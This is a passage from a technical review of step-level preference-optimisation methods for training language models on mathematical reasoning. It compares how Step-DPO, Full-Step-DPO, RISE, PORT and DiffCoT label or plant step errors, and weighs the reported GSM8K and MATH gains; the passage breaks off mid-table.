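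Many of these labels are wrong. The correct step "Shane gave Mark 14 × 3 = 42 buttons" gets a 0 whenever the solution later goes wrong, and an incorrect step gets a 1 whenever the solution reaches 28 by luck. The shortcut can still work because the reward model is trained on many solutions. If 70% of the solutions containing a step end correctly, 70% of that step's labels are 1, and the training loss pushes its score towards 0.7, which is close to what rollouts would estimate. A step that appears only in wrong solutions gets a score near 0.

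Next, they sample 32 solutions per problem and average the step scores within each. The four correct solutions with the highest averages and the four incorrect ones with the lowest form 16 pairs. For a chosen solution with $K_w$ steps and a rejected one with $K_l$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,c\,\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K_w} \alpha_i^w\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_i^w) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{K_l} \alpha_i^l\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_i^l)\Big]$$

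where $c$ is DPO's usual weight for the pair and each step's probability is conditional on the problem and the steps before it. The step weights are a softmax of the reward model's scores $r_i$:

$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

High-scoring steps get the most weight in the chosen solution, and low-scoring steps in the rejected one. The temperature γ controls how unequal the weights are.

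The main experiments used γ = 0.5, which makes the weighting mild. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can weigh more than $e^{0.5}$ ≈ 1.65 times as much as another in the same solution. Suppose a rejected solution has two sound steps followed by two bad ones, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights are about 21%, 21%, 28% and 30%. The sound steps still receive 42% of the downward push, compared with 50% under equal weights. With γ = 5, they would receive under 4%.

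Xu and colleagues state that their method becomes ordinary DPO as γ goes to zero, but this is only partly right. At γ = 0, each step in a solution of $K$ steps has weight $1/K$, whereas in DPO each step has weight 1. If both solutions in a pair have $K$ steps, the gradient is DPO's divided by $K$, and if $K$ is the same for every pair, changing the learning rate can make up the difference. But if the chosen solution has four steps and the rejected one eight, each chosen step has weight 1/4 and each rejected step 1/8, and no change of learning rate can make the method equivalent to DPO.

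They also compare the opposite limit, a very large γ, to Step-DPO, because only one step in each solution then counts. But that step need not be the first mistake, which is the one Step-DPO uses. In the example above, the fourth step has the lowest score, while the first mistake is the third step. The chosen and rejected steps may also follow different prefixes, whereas in Step-DPO they share the same prefix.

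Full-Step-DPO improved accuracy on all four backbones:

| Backbone | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 30.5 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 35.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 53.2 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 55.4 | 88.3 | 89.3 |

The two weaker backbones gained most. Xu and colleagues built the reward model from Qwen2-7B-SFT and its solutions, so their term "self-supervised" strictly fits only the last row. In the other rows, the scores came from a different model than the one being trained, and for the first two backbones that model was much stronger.

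Xu and colleagues' comparison of Full-Step-DPO with whole-solution DPO is weak evidence for the value of step weights, because their DPO runs went badly wrong. DPO cut the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2-7B-SFT from 88.3% to 27.3% and its MATH accuracy from 53.9% to 20.0%. DPO slightly raised MATH accuracy when Lai and colleagues ran it on the same model, so the collapse probably reflects the preference pairs or the settings. Full-Step-DPO with γ near zero is a better control, because it still divides by the number of steps but effectively ignores the step scores. When Xu and colleagues varied γ on MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy fell at very low and very high values. The scores therefore seem to help somewhat, at least on that model.

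### Does whole-solution DPO punish good early steps?

Whole-solution DPO also rejects the correct steps before an error, as Lai and colleagues complain, but only for some pairs, depending on how the two solutions begin.

Suppose both open with exactly the same text $p$, after which the chosen solution continues with $w$ and the rejected one with $l$. The log-probability of each solution is a sum over its parts, so the difference inside the DPO loss is

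$$[\Delta(p) + \Delta(w \mid p)] - [\Delta(p) + \Delta(l \mid p)] = \Delta(w \mid p) - \Delta(l \mid p)$$

If two six-step solutions share their first four steps word for word, DPO neither rewards nor penalises those steps, because the shared text cancels out of the loss and contributes no gradient. Zhang and colleagues derive this result and illustrate it with two solutions that both compute 5 + 4 = 9, after which one gives 9 + 2 as 11 and the other as 15, so only the last token affects the training.

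The complaint does hold when the model samples the two solutions independently, as in Pang and colleagues' work. One solution might begin "Shane gave Mark 14 × 3 = 42 buttons" and the other "Three times 14 is 42". If the second solution later goes wrong, DPO lowers the probability of its opening, even though the opening is correct.

Zhang and colleagues object to whole-solution pairs because DPO on them teaches the model nothing about the steps both solutions share. Solutions from one search tree often start with the same steps, which made up 28% of their length on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions. Step pairs compare each shared step with the alternatives at the same point in the tree. When Zhang and colleagues switched from step pairs to whole-solution pairs on Bamboogle, accuracy fell by 4.6% in relative terms, which for Llama 2 7B is about 1.5 points, or two questions.

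*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) raises the related concern that wrong solutions may share long correct prefixes with right ones, which leads to "weak credit assignment". When the prefix is identical in both solutions, its terms cancel in the DPO loss, so DPO does not penalise it. However, DPO does penalise correct steps that come after the mistake. If a rejected solution writes 54 instead of 56 and then correctly halves it to get 27, DPO penalises the division along with the mistake. Step-DPO avoids this by cutting off the rejected solution after the wrong step.

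The same algebra supports Xu and colleagues' view that Step-DPO resembles "a data construction method" more than a new loss. Moving the prefix of a Step-DPO pair from the prompt into both texts leaves the loss unchanged, because the prefix cancels. Step-DPO therefore differs from DPO only in its choice of pairs, which share a correct opening and stop one step later. The same is true of Chain of Preference Optimization, so the gains from both methods depend on how good the pairs are.

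Full-Step-DPO changes the loss itself, so the opening steps that two solutions share no longer cancel out. Suppose the four-step rejected solution above is paired with a four-step chosen one whose steps all score 0.9. A sound step that appears in both gets an upward weight of 25% and a downward weight of 21%. This leaves a small upward push, which is the signal that Zhang and colleagues found missing.

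### Search values and uncertain tokens

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, get their step labels from Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a promising branch of partial solutions, adds candidate next steps, and looks one step further. A right final answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an unfinished solution 0. Each score updates a running average for every step on the branch. When two steps follow the same prefix, the one with the higher average is labelled as chosen.

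The method also adds a small output layer that learns to predict these values. The loss has three parts: the step-level DPO loss, a term that makes the layer rank chosen steps above rejected ones, and a term that keeps the DPO margin close to the difference in predicted values. On DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, which could run Python code for its calculations, the method reached 81.7% on GSM8K and 59.5% on MATH, compared with 78.9% and 57.1% for whole-solution DPO. Without the third term, the scores were 80.2% and 58.3%, so roughly half of the gain over whole-solution DPO came from that term rather than from comparing steps.

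Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, branch at the token to which the model gave the lowest probability when it wrote the solution, rather than looking for mistakes. A reward model scores the eight most probable tokens at that point. The highest-scoring token starts the chosen text and the lowest-scoring one the rejected text. The model continues both until it next becomes very unsure or finishes. A "step" here is a stretch of text between uncertain tokens, so it need not match a line of working.

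They branch at this point because, in a small pilot study, about 75% of first errors came after the least confident token. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If first errors come on average three quarters of the way through a solution, a randomly chosen point would come before them just as often.

Lu and colleagues' method raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.4 to 3.5 points on five backbones and MATH accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points. One of their experiments suggests that the choice of branching point does not explain the gain. They took the Step-DPO dataset and cut its texts at the least confident token instead of at the first mistake. On GSM8K, MetaMath-Llama-8B then scored 84.4%, compared with 84.8% for the original cuts and 85.3% for the full method. Qwen2-7B-SFT showed the same order (88.1%, 88.4% and 88.6%). The differences are within the noise, but they give no sign that cutting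 at the least confident token works better than cutting at the first mistake. Training on the model's own text may explain more of the gain.

### What step labels cost and how they go wrong

| Source of the label | Method | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Chain of Preference Optimization | A tree search for every question | The judge shares the model's false beliefs |
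| GPT-4 or a human reader | Step-DPO | A careful reading of every wrong solution | The reader may misplace the first mistake |
| Results of later steps | Step-level value preference optimisation | Up to ten search trees per question | A few lucky or unlucky results can decide a label |
| Reward model trained on final answers | Full-Step-DPO | 32 solutions per problem and one training run | False steps in correct solutions count as good |
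| Reward model at an uncertain token | Confidence-guided optimisation | One solution per problem and eight scored tokens | Nobody checks where either branch leads |

A model can label its own steps without outside help, but this takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues' tree search with Llama 2 7B took an average of 1,749 seconds per question on one GPU, or about 97 hours for 200 questions. Xu and colleagues needed 8.5 GPU-hours to build the training data for their reward model from roughly 10,000 problems. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and software differed.

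Self-judgement also can't correct errors in the model's own knowledge. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks when the author of "Annabel Lee" joined the army. The search selects a path that dates Edgar Allan Poe's enlistment to August 16, 1827, and answers "1827". The year is right, but Poe enlisted in May. In training, a step with a factual error like this would be used as a chosen step.

A stronger judge should make fewer such errors, though it makes the method depend on another company's model or on paid readers. Smaller judges may be good enough for some purposes. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B to score solutions for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and the model's overall scores correlated at 0.85 with actual correctness. That figure is for whole solutions, and finding the first wrong step is a different task.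 Mohsin and colleagues also warn that small or poorly calibrated judges could add noise.

Some methods use a reader such as GPT-4 to judge whether a step is true. Rollouts, tree search and Xu and colleagues' reward model instead estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step, so a true step can score low. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, Mike buys speakers and tyres but decides against buying some CDs, and the question is how much he spent on car parts. Two models both calculate the price of the CDs as 3 × $4.58 = $13.74. The reward model gave this step 0.30 in the solution that went on to add the $13.74 to the total, and 0.74 in the one that left it out. Xu and colleagues present the scores as reflecting the correctness of each step, but the calculation is identical in both solutions. The steps are worded differently, and one wording apparently leads to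 the wrong total more often.

One advantage of training on rollout scores is that they can discourage steps that are true but distracting, which a check for truth would accept. But the scores depend on the model's ability, so a sound approach that the model usually carries out incorrectly gets a low score, and a false step that it usually recovers from gets a high one. The scores are also noisy when they are based on few samples.

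How much these errors matter depends on how the method uses the labels. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), which repeats Step-DPO with fresh data in each round, points out that the loss needs only a comparison between steps that follow the same prefix. A judge that overrates both steps equally still ranks them correctly. Full-Step-DPO is more vulnerable to these errors because it compares scores from different points in a solution and averages them to select the pairs.

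Few experiments change only the source of the labels. Xu and colleagues increased the number of rollouts behind their reward model's labels, and accuracy changed by only about a point, but they measured this by using the reward model to pick the best of 15 solutions, not by training on its scores. Lu and colleagues came closer to isolating the label source when they replaced their reward model with Math-Shepherd, an older one whose labels came from rollouts, and trained again. GSM8K accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.1% on MetaMath-Llama-8B and from 88.6% to 88.2% on Qwen2-7B-SFT, while MATH accuracy fell by 0.1 points on each.

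## Does training on planted errors protect against real ones?

Researchers who plant a mistake in a correct step already know which version is wrong, so they don't need a judge, a search tree or a reward model to identify it. They can also choose the kinds of mistakes to plant and target those a model makes most often. But if the planted mistakes differ too much from real ones, the model may learn to reject only the planted kind.

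### Three ways to spoil a correct solution

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) fine-tune a model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K's training set, then run DPO on single steps, with the human's next step as the chosen text. To make the rejected text, they replace every digit in that step with a random one and change nothing else, skipping steps without digits. In a second version, a weaker model such as Llama-7B writes the rejected step. Because a weak model is sometimes right, they corrupt the digits in its steps too.

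Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, let the model make its own errors but choose where they can begin. They take a correct solution by the model, cut it after a random step, and have the model continue at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because starting higher could produce garbled text. They resample until the final answer is wrong. The rest of the original solution becomes the chosen text, and the wrong continuation becomes the rejected text. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs. The method only loosely controls where the error occurs, since the first mistake can come several steps after the cut, and it doesn't control the kind of error.

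RISE (error-injected self-editing) gives the most control. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask the model to edit steps of its own correct solutions so that they contain one of five errors: a miscalculation, a wrong number or symbol, a missing term, two swapped terms, or a wrong operation sign. An edit changes about ten tokens. Each problem contributes one edited pair for Qwen2 models or three for Llama 3.1, plus one ordinary pair of a right and a wrong solution. Because an edited step is nearly identical to the original, the loss includes a weak imitation term that applies only when the chosen text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

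The button problem has a correct solution in three steps:

1. Shane gave Mark 14 × 3 = 42 buttons.
2. Mark then had 42 + 14 = 56.
3. Sam took 56 ÷ 2 = 28, so Mark has 28 left.

Suppose each method spoils the solution after step 1. These invented examples show what the rejected text might be:

| Method | Rejected text | Chosen text |
|---|---|---|
| PORT, digit corruption | Mark then had 70 + 38 = 91. | Step 2 |
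| PORT, weak model | Sam took half of 83, which is 50. (Before digit corruption: half of 42, which is 21.) | Step 2 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Sam took half of the 42 buttons. Mark has 42 − 21 = 21 left. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| RISE, miscalculation | Mark then had 42 + 14 = 54. | Step 2 |
| RISE, missing term | Mark then had 42. | Step 2 |

The training signal starts where the two texts first differ, because their shared opening cancels out. In the RISE miscalculation, they first differ at the result of the sum, so training favours 56 over 54 after the same words. The digit-corrupted step differs from its first number onwards. It teaches the model to carry 42 over from the previous step, but it doesn't compare a right and a wrong answer to the same sum, because the corrupted answer, 91, follows a different sum, 70 + 38. The Step-Controlled texts differ in their plan, since the rejected one halves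 the buttons before adding the original 14.

Random digits have the advantage of almost always being wrong. Of the million ways to fill the six digits in step 2, only about 0.5% make a correct sum, and nearly all of those use numbers that don't belong in the problem. But a model would rarely write "70 + 38" here on its own, so we may learn little from this pair about its real mistakes.

### How much the planted errors add

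Lahlou and colleagues trained Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, and report relative gains of up to 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra set also called AQuA-RAT. In percentage points, these are gains of 4.6 and 5.9. They come from separate runs, one trained on GSM8K with three corrupted versions of each step and the other trained on AQuA:

| Training of Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
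|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| SFT on GSM8K | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| Digit corruption, one version per step | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| Digit corruption, three versions per step | 59.3 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-7B's steps with corrupted digits | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| Digit corruption, trained on AQuA | 57.7 | 37.4 | 76.9 |

Lahlou and colleagues picked their DPO settings by accuracy on GSM8K's test problems, which probably inflates the GSM8K gain. SFT also accounts for 0.8 points of that 4.6-point gain. Neither problem affects the AQuA gain, because they reused the GSM8K settings and SFT left AQuA accuracy unchanged at 31.5%. But AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the 5.9-point gain is 15 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. They repeated some of the experiments on Mistral-7B, where every version beat the untrained model's 38.5% on GSM8K.

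The weak model's steps look more like real mistakes than random digits do, yet they helped less. When Gemma-2B generated the steps, GSM8K accuracy fell slightly, to 53.7%. This is possibly because the human's step and the weak model's step differ in style as well as correctness, so the loss can fall without the model learning anything about errors.

For Step-Controlled DPO, the relevant comparison is with plain DPO on about the same number of pairs. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH:

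| Backbone | Before DPO | Plain DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to use code | 76.8 / 43.2 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 86.4 / 55.8 | 88.2 / 57.5 | 88.5 / 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO scores higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Half of these differences are well within the noise of a single run, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the runs because of the expense. The MathCoder result also overstates the advantage, because adding more ordinary pairs made that model worse. With fewer pairs, plain DPO reached 79.2% and 42.9%, within 1.2 and 0.4 points of Step-Controlled DPO.

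They also colour the tokens of a few wrong solutions by how much training changed their probability, and say their method highlights the errors better than plain DPO. According to the captions, though, the darker tokens gained more probability, which would mean training had made the errors more likely. The sign may be reversed, but a few selected solutions are weak evidence in any case.

RISE has the largest headline gain. With 4,500 training samples, Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. The second gain is 7.7 points, not the 7.9 that Xu and colleagues state. Most of it doesn't depend on the planted errors, as their own comparisons show:

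| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT on the same correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both kinds of pair (RISE) | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Adding the edited pairs to the ordinary ones raised scores by 0.1 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 1.1 points on each. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions, without any rejected text, gave 6.9 of the 7.7 points gained on MATH.

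RISE also beats Step-DPO by 4.1 points on MATH in the paper's main comparison, using training problems from the same collection and no labels from GPT-4. But the Step-DPO score, 55.8%, matches the one Lai and colleagues got with their own fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, which scored 54.8% before Step-DPO. The two methods therefore seem to have had different starting points, so the 4.1 points can't be attributed to the planted errors.

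### Varying the kind of error

The five error types in RISE make up about 75% of Qwen2-7B's mistakes on MATH and 71% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. If a model learned only to avoid the errors it saw in the rejected text, the choice of errors should matter a lot.

Changing which type of planted error was most common made little difference to overall accuracy. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 59.0% on MATH when miscalculations were most common, 58.6% when wrong substitutions were, and 58.7% when missing terms were, compared with 59.9% for the random mix. GSM8K scores stayed within 0.6 points of one another. Xu and colleagues conclude that a varied mix works best, though its lead of about one point on MATH is only slightly larger than the noise.

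They also dropped the error types and just told the model to introduce an error, which gave 88.3% on GSM8K and 59.7% on MATH, almost exactly the same as before. The type may still matter, because changing a number is the easiest way to spoil a calculation, and the model may have planted many of the same errors without being told to.

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, used a wider range of error types and measured the effect on several tasks. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct insert errors into good answers to a broad collection of assistant questions, then trained it with KTO, the relative of DPO that doesn't need matched pairs. The inserted errors included correctness errors (wrong facts or calculations), logic errors, and hallucinations (invented information). TruthfulQA, in the last column, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

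| Planted errors | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| No type specified | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| Correctness and logic | 52.9 | 79.8 | 52.6 |
| All three | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

The results only partly support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that planting the errors typical of a task improves performance on that task. On TruthfulQA, hallucinations helped more than any other single error type, but errors of no specified type already gave 13 of the 18 points gained. On GSM8K, correctness errors, which include miscalculations, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, while hallucinations raised it by 1.9. Correctness and logic errors each lowered GSM8K accuracy when used alone but raised it by 7.3 points when combined. This is hard to explain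 whether the model learns to avoid particular types of error or errors in general.

The mathematics scores before training are also suspiciously low. Xu and colleagues measured the same model, without further training, at 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.4% on MATH. None of Rao and colleagues' trained versions comes near those figures, so the gain may come partly from the model learning to give answers in a form that their scoring accepts.

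*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Misra and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right and in the required format. Reinforcement learning alone reached 35.0%. Fine-tuning first on eight three-line examples with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised this to 69.3%, while fine-tuning first on full correct solutions raised it to 60.7%. The nonsense can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they attribute the benefit to layout. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, but their result suggests that a higher score after training on wrong text doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

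Severity mattered in Rao and colleagues' experiments too. They asked for four levels of error without specifying a type. The average score across all their tests was 64.3 before training. It rose to 66.4 with minor errors and 68.5 with major ones, but was only 64.4 when the rejected answers were almost entirely wrong. A rejected answer apparently has to be clearly wrong but otherwise close to a good one. Digit corruption fits this description because it randomises the numbers but leaves the wording intact.

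No short list of error types covers everything a model gets wrong. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) sorts naturally occurring wrong solutions into 9 types and 22 subtypes, and argues that this variety is why training on them helps with unfamiliar problems. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, which covers questions about audio recordings, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) also favour variety, but they have a language model write the wrong reasoning. They argue that one model's own mistakes are too uniform and too particular to that model.

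### Avoiding one mistake or writing more carefully

The gains may come from the model learning to avoid the particular error it saw in the rejected texts, or from it learning a general preference for careful text. In the first case, errors of the planted type should become rarer while others stay as common as before, and tasks where the planted error can't occur should not improve. In the second, all kinds of error should become rarer, and the type planted should hardly matter.

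Counts of each kind of error can settle this, but overall accuracy can't. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in wrong solutions to MATH problems, and GPT-4o was right in 46 of the 50 cases they checked. RISE reduced both wrong substitutions and missing terms, but plain DPO reduced neither. Errors outside the five types, mostly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common after either kind of training. This favours the first reading, because a more careful model should also misunderstand less. But part of the increase may be an artefact, because if training removes an early slip, a later misunderstanding in the same solution becomes the first error and is counted.

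The cleanest test of transfer is a task with no numbers, such as LastLetterConcat, where the model joins the last letters of several words and so can't make a digit error. Digit corruption raised Falcon2-11B's accuracy on it from 16.7% to 18.7%, but SFT alone accounted for 0.7 points of that gain. The standard error with 500 questions is about 1.7 points, so the gain is too small to be evidence of transfer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, training with one corrupted version per step made no difference. The largest gain there, 1.6 points, came from combining digit corruption with Llama-7B's steps, which contain errors in words as well as numbers. This is the result expected under the first reading, but the gain is again too small to rely on.

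RISE seems to transfer better. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 43.9% to 47.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and from 21.5% to 23.2% on the individual cells of logic puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.3 points on HumanEval, compared with 4.9 from plain DPO, but lost 1.5 points on the puzzles. Some of the planted errors, such as using the wrong variable or leaving out a term, can also occur in programs.

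The rejected texts made a larger difference in the comparison with SFT. SFT on the same correct solutions cut HumanEval accuracy to 31.1% and puzzle accuracy to 12.5%. Plain DPO kept both scores close to where they started (45.1% and 20.8%), so the protection came from having rejected texts at all, whether or not they contained planted errors. Kadlčík and Štefánik's arithmetic models showed a similar pattern on unfamiliar problem sets.

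Step-Controlled DPO offers some evidence against the narrowest version of the first reading, in which the model just learns to do arithmetic. The gain over plain DPO was larger for the Mistral-7B model that uses code, which does much of its arithmetic by running programs, than for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which does its arithmetic in text. The two models differ in other ways, including the value of β, so the comparison is only suggestive.

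General carefulness doesn't explain all the results either. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on all three types of error, its TruthfulQA score rose from 36.2% to 55.0%, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.1% to 72.2% and its MATH score fell from 28.0% to 25.8%. More plausibly, models learn to avoid small, local errors, including some kinds that weren't planted, but not bad reasoning in general.

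To test that account, researchers could train several models, each on a single type of planted error but with the same chosen texts, and then count the errors of every type in the models' solutions. When Xu and colleagues varied the dominant error, they reported only accuracy. They counted errors by type only for the standard mix.

Another useful design keeps every result the same in both texts. *From Proof to Program* (2025) applies it to GPT-4.1, which solves problems with the help of code. The model rewrites parts of a correct solution so that they skip reasoning or rely on the code's output, and the method keeps only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results. Neither text can be identified by a wrong number, so any improvement has to come from a preference about the reasoning itself.

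Even when training on planted errors makes real errors rarer, it doesn't teach the model to recover from them. As in Step-DPO, the prefix is always correct, so the model never practises continuing from a mistake such as "42 + 14 = 54".

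## Can a model be trained to revise earlier steps while writing later ones?

Unlike Step-DPO and the planted-error methods, DiffCoT (Cao et al., Findings of the ACL, July 2026) trains on prefixes that contain weak or wrong steps. Each time the model adds a step, it also rewrites the last few, so it can correct a recent mistake.

### Noise as a ranking of steps

DiffCoT borrows its central idea from diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. Researchers add random noise to a picture in many small stages until nothing recognisable is left, and train a model to undo one stage at a time. The trained model can turn pure noise into a new picture. It can change any part of the picture until the last stage, whereas an ordinary language model doesn't revise words it has already written.

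*Diffusion of Thoughts* (2024) carried out the reasoning inside a diffusion language model, with noised data in place of written steps. Cao and colleagues keep an ordinary language model, which writes one token after another, and apply diffusion only to whole steps, so they can fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one.

The method collects several candidates for each step of a solution and ranks them by quality. The best candidate counts as clean, and the others count as noisier the lower they rank. Removing noise from a step means replacing it with a higher-ranked candidate.

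The candidate steps come from a search that builds a solution one step at a time. At each prefix, the backbone writes four possible next steps and DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, writes a fifth. The search runs eight rollouts from each candidate to measure its success rate, adds the candidate with the highest rate to the prefix, and repeats until the solution is complete. A five-step solution therefore takes 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 rollouts. Cao and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search, but the procedure in their appendix is simpler because it follows only the best candidate at each step.

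Their example is a problem about a truck that holds 26 pink hard hats, 15 green and 24 yellow. Carl takes 4 pink hats. John takes 6 pink hats and twice as many green ones. The truck is left with 16 pink, 3 green and 24 yellow hats, or 43 in total. These are the candidates for the first two steps, with the wording shortened:

| Step | Candidate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 26 pink hats at first. Carl takes 4, which leaves 26 − 4 = 22. | 0.75 |
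| 1 | There are 26 pink hats at first. | 0.5 |
| 1 | There are 26 + 15 + 24 = 65 hats at first. | 0.5 |
| 1 | 26 − 4 = ? | 0.125 |
| 1 | 26 pink hats − 4 pink hats = 22 pink hats | 0.0 |
| 2 | John takes 6 pink hats, leaving 16, and 12 green hats, leaving 3. | 1.0 |
| 2 | John takes 6 pink hats, leaving 16. | 0.625 |
| 2 | Carl takes 4 pink hats, leaving 22. | 0.5 |
| 2 | John takes 6 pink hats, so he takes 6 green hats too, leaving 9. | 0.125 |
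| 2 | John takes 6 pink and 6 green hats, leaving 9 green. | 0.0 |

### What a success rate measures

At step 2, the ranking correctly places the two candidates that misread the problem last. At step 1, however, the best and worst candidates make the same correct subtraction. Six of eight rollouts succeeded after the candidate written in full sentences, and none succeeded after the one that gave only the equation.

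Chance alone is unlikely to explain this result, because if both candidates were equally good, one of them would get all six successes only 0.7% of the time. The wording of a step probably affects what the model writes next, though a single published example can't establish this. Rollout labels include that effect, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes them from judgements of whether a step is correct. DiffCoT ranks a true statement as the noisiest version of its step, so "noise" here does not mean error.

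Some of the ranking is also due to chance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that the number of successful rollouts is only a sample, and repeating the procedure from the same prefix could give a different number. With eight rollouts, the standard error of a success rate can be as high as 0.18. All five candidates for step 3 of the hard-hat problem state that the 24 yellow hats are still there, yet their rates range from 0.75 to 1.0, so the ranking treats one as clean and another as the noisiest. If each had a true rate of 0.85, at least one of the five would get a perfect score about 80% of the time. One version of the example lists the same sentence twice, with rates of 0.75 and 0.875.

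A rate of zero is no more certain. If the model's true success rate from a step is 20%, all eight rollouts will fail about one time in six. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that estimates of zero are common with few rollouts per prefix, and that a higher rate can follow later in the same solution.

Li and colleagues tried to limit the harm from noisy labels by training a process reward model to predict both a success rate and how reliable that prediction is. They used the model to choose the best of 16 answers to mathematics problems with images. Across four reward-model backbones, it improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard process reward model trained on the same rollouts. Their selection rule also marks down solutions with many uncertain steps, so better training on noisy labels may account for only part of the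 gain.

More rollouts would reduce this kind of noise, but the labels would still depend on the model that writes the rollouts. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared rollout labels with human judgements of the same steps. They used seven Qwen models to write the rollouts and counted a step as correct if any rollout reached the right answer. The labels matched the human judgements on only 61% to 67% of steps. Using a bigger model didn't help. The largest model (32 billion parameters) reached 63%, while the smallest models (1.5 billion) reached about 66%.

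Wrong steps often passed because the model corrected them later. Xie and colleagues had another model find the rollouts that succeeded only by revising the step. Counting those as failures raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. The researchers also report that a reward model trained on labels without this change gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. DiffCoT's ranking uses the success rate, which is less lenient than accepting any single success but can still credit a wrong step that the model later corrects.

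Producing the labels also takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that running eight rollouts from each of nearly a million steps takes about 23,000 GPU-hours. Cao and colleagues limit the compute by training on only 300 to 500 problems from each dataset.

### Rewriting a window of recent steps

A model using DiffCoT reads the problem and all the steps so far, then rewrites a window of recent steps and adds a new one. The new versions replace the old ones, and the window moves forward by one step. The model therefore revises each step several times before it leaves the window, after which the step can't change.

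In training, Cao and colleagues add more noise to later steps than to earlier ones. The oldest step in the window is the top-ranked candidate, and each step after it is a lower-ranked candidate than the one before, so the newest step is the noisiest. Standard diffusion would give every step the same amount of noise at a given stage, which they argue suits reasoning badly because later steps depend on earlier ones. They take their noise schedule from Diffusion Forcing, a 2024 method for generating sequences.

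The loss is DPO applied to two versions of the window, both conditioned on the problem and all the steps so far, including the flawed ones. The chosen window contains the top-ranked version of each recent step and of the next step. The rejected window repeats the recent steps unchanged and adds the lowest-ranked version of the next step.

With a window of two steps, the hard-hat candidates could give this training pair:

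| Text | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 26 − 4 = 22 pink | 15 − 6 = 9 green | Not yet written |
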